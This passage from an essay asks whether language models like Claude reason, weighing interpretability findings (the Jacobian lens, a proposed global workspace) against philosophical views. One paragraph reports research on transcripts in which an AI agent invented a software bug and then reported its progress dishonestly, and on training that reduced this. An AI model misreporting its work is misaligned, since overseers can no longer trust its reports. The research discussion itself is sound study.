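Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network and for what it represents. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. F12 is a vehicle, and "rabbit" is its content. "Planning" describes what the model does with the representation, so it is neither vehicle nor content. Only experiments on the rest of the line can support the claim about planning, because passages about rabbits can support only the claim about content.

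A neutral name also gives less guidance about what to look for next. Someone who knew only that F12 affected one couplet would have no particular reason to look for a similar feature in the next poem. The name "planned word" suggests that there might be one, and there often was. McDermott's test is better used to check meaningful names than to ban them permanently.

The Jacobian lens labels directions automatically, but this doesn't avoid the problem. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied an unrelated sentence. The word "bridge" appeared in the lens anyway, along with "damn". Across 40 such concepts, "damn" reached the top five words in 82% of trials with this instruction, and in none when the instruction was to think about the concept. They tentatively interpret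 this as a sign that the model monitors its own thinking. But as they acknowledge, they haven't shown that the failure to suppress the thought caused the word. The instruction alone might have caused it, because people who try not to think of something usually fail, and this is described in a great deal of text. The lens establishes that the state tends to make the model say "damn", but not that the model noticed a mistake.

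"Reasoning" can be tested in the same way. If we use a neutral name for whatever Claude did with (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it is still true that replacing the intermediate value 21 with 63 makes 133 more likely, but we no longer have a reason to expect that Claude could explain its method. People who have just worked out a sum can usually retrace their steps, but Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the graph of its computation.

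### The wrong kind of thing

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan urged caution with words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks". He says that someone who gives a model the words "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the distribution of words in human text, rather than asking for a deduction. People also learn words like "believes" in a shared world, where they can check what they say against what they see, which a bare language model can't do.

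The point about likely words comes close to the redescription fallacy when used as an argument about reasoning, since deducing the conclusion is one way to find the likely words. The point about the shared world is better, but it applies more to belief than to reasoning. A person can work out what would follow if Ana were older than Ben without believing that she is. A model that has no contact with people could still combine the two statements about their ages.

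Some philosophers would reply that the computation isn't reasoning in the full sense, which they take to be a change in what someone believes or intends. Millière and Buckner note that on such accounts, lacking beliefs is enough to show that a model can't reason. But whether models have beliefs is partly an empirical question. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a belief-like state should track the truth, be consistent with other such states, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model says. Existing methods haven't found states that meet all four conditions. The truth probes that Herrmann and Levinstein had criticised did worse than chance on negated statements.

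Many philosophers also reject accounts this demanding, because such accounts exclude unconscious reasoning and most reasoning by animals. If someone requires a reasoner to be responsible for its inferences, as Boghossian does, then swapping Texas for California doesn't show whether the model reasons. But they can reserve the word "reasoning" for something else and still accept everything the experiment showed, including that the model used Texas to find Austin. They can also predict the same results for the next experiment as someone who calls the computation reasoning.

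### Standards that people would fail

Buckner argues that sceptics often make the opposite mistake, which he calls anthropofabulation. They compare animals and machines with an idealised human who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) describe two forms of anthropocentric bias in judging language models. One is to assume that a model which fails a test lacks the ability being tested, when something else may have prevented the model from using it. The other is to dismiss a model's successful method because it differs from the ones people use.

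Failure on a task can mislead us about what a network has learned. The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock still did badly on new sums when its circuit for rotation was nearly complete. It would also be a mistake to deny that Claude calculates 36 + 59 because its method lacks a carry, since that would make the schoolbook method part of the definition of calculation.

How well people reason also depends on the subject matter. In the Wason selection task, participants choose which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule has been broken. They do much better when the rule concerns under-age drinking than when it concerns letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner report that language models show similar effects, and that models are less confident on the problems that take people longer.

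People's accuracy also depends on the topic, so a sceptic can't argue that a model doesn't reason merely because its accuracy does. The similarity isn't evidence that the model does reason, since it could be reproducing mistakes from the human writing it was trained on. If unfamiliar letters make a model fail, researchers still have to find out whether the letters disrupted a general procedure or the model never had one.

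Dehaene and Naccache compare Claude's mistaken account of how it adds numbers with choice blindness, in which people explain a choice they didn't make. If an inaccurate account of one's own thinking ruled out reasoning, it would rule out a lot of human reasoning too.

### Taking the words literally

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that people should take mental descriptions of language models at face value. Millière and Buckner summarise the argument as follows. People are good at recognising when someone has answered a question, and the same everyday practice leads them to say, literally, that a model has answered one. This gives them a strong initial reason to believe that it has. Answering makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that the model answers also justifies saying that it has beliefs and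 intentions.

Facts about a system's processing can count against a description that everyday practice supports. Block's machine would also seem to answer questions, but most people would probably change their minds about its beliefs if they learned that it had looked up every reply, even if they still said that it "answered". This doesn't refute Cappelen and Dever's argument, which still gives us a reason to start with the ordinary words, but the argument doesn't justify ignoring what researchers find inside the model.

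Daniel Dennett offered a different justification, based on prediction. A person playing chess against a computer can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and can see which pieces are under attack, without knowing anything about its program. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it that way predicts its behaviour well over a wide range of situations. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett added that a pattern is real if using it gives a shorter description of the data than listing every detail would.

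On Dennett's view, saying "it reasons" is justified if it predicts the model's answers. Looking inside the model still matters, because the answers people have already seen may fit several descriptions that lead to different predictions about the next ones. Someone who thinks that Claude carries when it adds 36 and 59 would expect 85 if it forgets the carry. The graph shows that Claude estimates the sum, which gives a reason to expect an occasional 105 as well, since an estimate can be too high or too low.

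Interventions also produce behaviour, so a follower of Dennett can count a correct prediction about their results as further predictive success. The claim that a model used Texas to reach Austin predicts that it will say "Sacramento" when its representation of Texas is replaced with one of California. The claim that it merely knows its capitals doesn't predict this. But the intentional stance was never meant to identify the steps inside a system. It can justify saying that a model draws sensible conclusions while leaving open how the model reaches them, and the working sense of reasoning concerns how it reaches them.

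### The "global workspace" in Claude

Researchers recently had a chance to debate this question over an actual finding, which had been given a label from global workspace theory in neuroscience. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all of them. People can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

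In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues claim that the representations they found with the Jacobian lens play a role in Claude similar to that of a global workspace in the brain. The model can report them, bring them up when instructed to, use them in unspoken reasoning and apply them to different tasks, while much of its routine processing doesn't use them. They don't claim that Claude has the architecture that global workspace theory ascribes to the brain. Claude has no obviously separate processors, nothing loops back within a forward pass, and it is unclear whether representations compete for entry as sharply as they do in people. They also regard the lens as an incomplete approximation of whatever workspace the model has.

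Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop the theory, so they know it very well and also have some stake in finding it confirmed. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache accept most of the parallels, including the broad connections between these representations and the rest of the network. They also list differences:

- In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. The first draft hadn't shown this in Claude, though a later analysis found that ambiguous evidence does quickly settle into one interpretation.
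- The lens finds about 25 active concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Many of the 25 overlap, and a later estimate was about six distinct ideas.
- The brain probably has dedicated workspace neurons, whereas in Claude the same units also carry everything else.
- Brain activity can sustain itself in loops. A transformer has only its successive layers and the text it writes.

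The label led to new experiments, which McDermott could not say of UNDERSTAND. Dehaene and Naccache proposed tests that psychologists use on people, and one of these inspired the experiment in which Claude had to avoid naming France. Another led to sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing the lens representations made Claude worse at supplying the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

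Gurnee and colleagues also made their own prediction. If silent reasoning uses representations of things the model might say, then training a model on what it would say if asked to reflect should change its behavior even when it isn't asked. They tested this on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and now had to report its progress. After the training, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22. Neel Nanda liked the experiment but thought it was weak evidence for the account, since several other theories could have led researchers to try the same training. A successful prediction supports a label only to the extent that people wouldn't have made the prediction without the label.

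In another commentary in Dehaene and colleagues, four researchers associated with Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the possible moral status of AI systems, distinguish three claims combined in the term "global workspace". The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible use. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace as global workspace theory describes it, with separate modules that all receive its contents. The researchers find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. They don't object to the name, but they note that Gurnee and colleagues haven't shown that there are modules.

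They also note that the argument may be circular, because the lens selects directions for their influence on later text. The wide effects of these directions are therefore weak evidence of a single stream. Different representations could each influence the output by a separate route and have little else in common.

Very little of this matters to the claim that Claude reasons. The swaps with 21 and 42 would be just as good evidence if arithmetic had a set of representations that no other task could use. A workspace also wouldn't guarantee reasoning, since a network could make a remembered fact available to all its parts without inferring anything from it. Gurnee and colleagues also call the workspace representations the J-space, after the Jacobian. That name is nearly neutral, and every result about the sum can be stated with it alone.

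Nanda likewise accepts the finding about shared intermediate results but offers no strong opinion on whether the space that holds them resembles a global workspace. The comparison seemed to produce useful predictions, but Nanda warns that it is easy to read too much into such successes in hindsight.

Even so, Nanda's own terms for the finding are "cognitive space" and "working memory", and the second also comes from psychology. It suits a state that holds 21 until the model doubles it. But items in human working memory fade within seconds, while Gurnee and colleagues point out that a transformer's attention can retrieve what earlier layers computed at any previous token, with no such loss. Someone who took "working memory" literally would expect Claude to forget an intermediate result as the text grew longer, and nothing in the experiments supports that.
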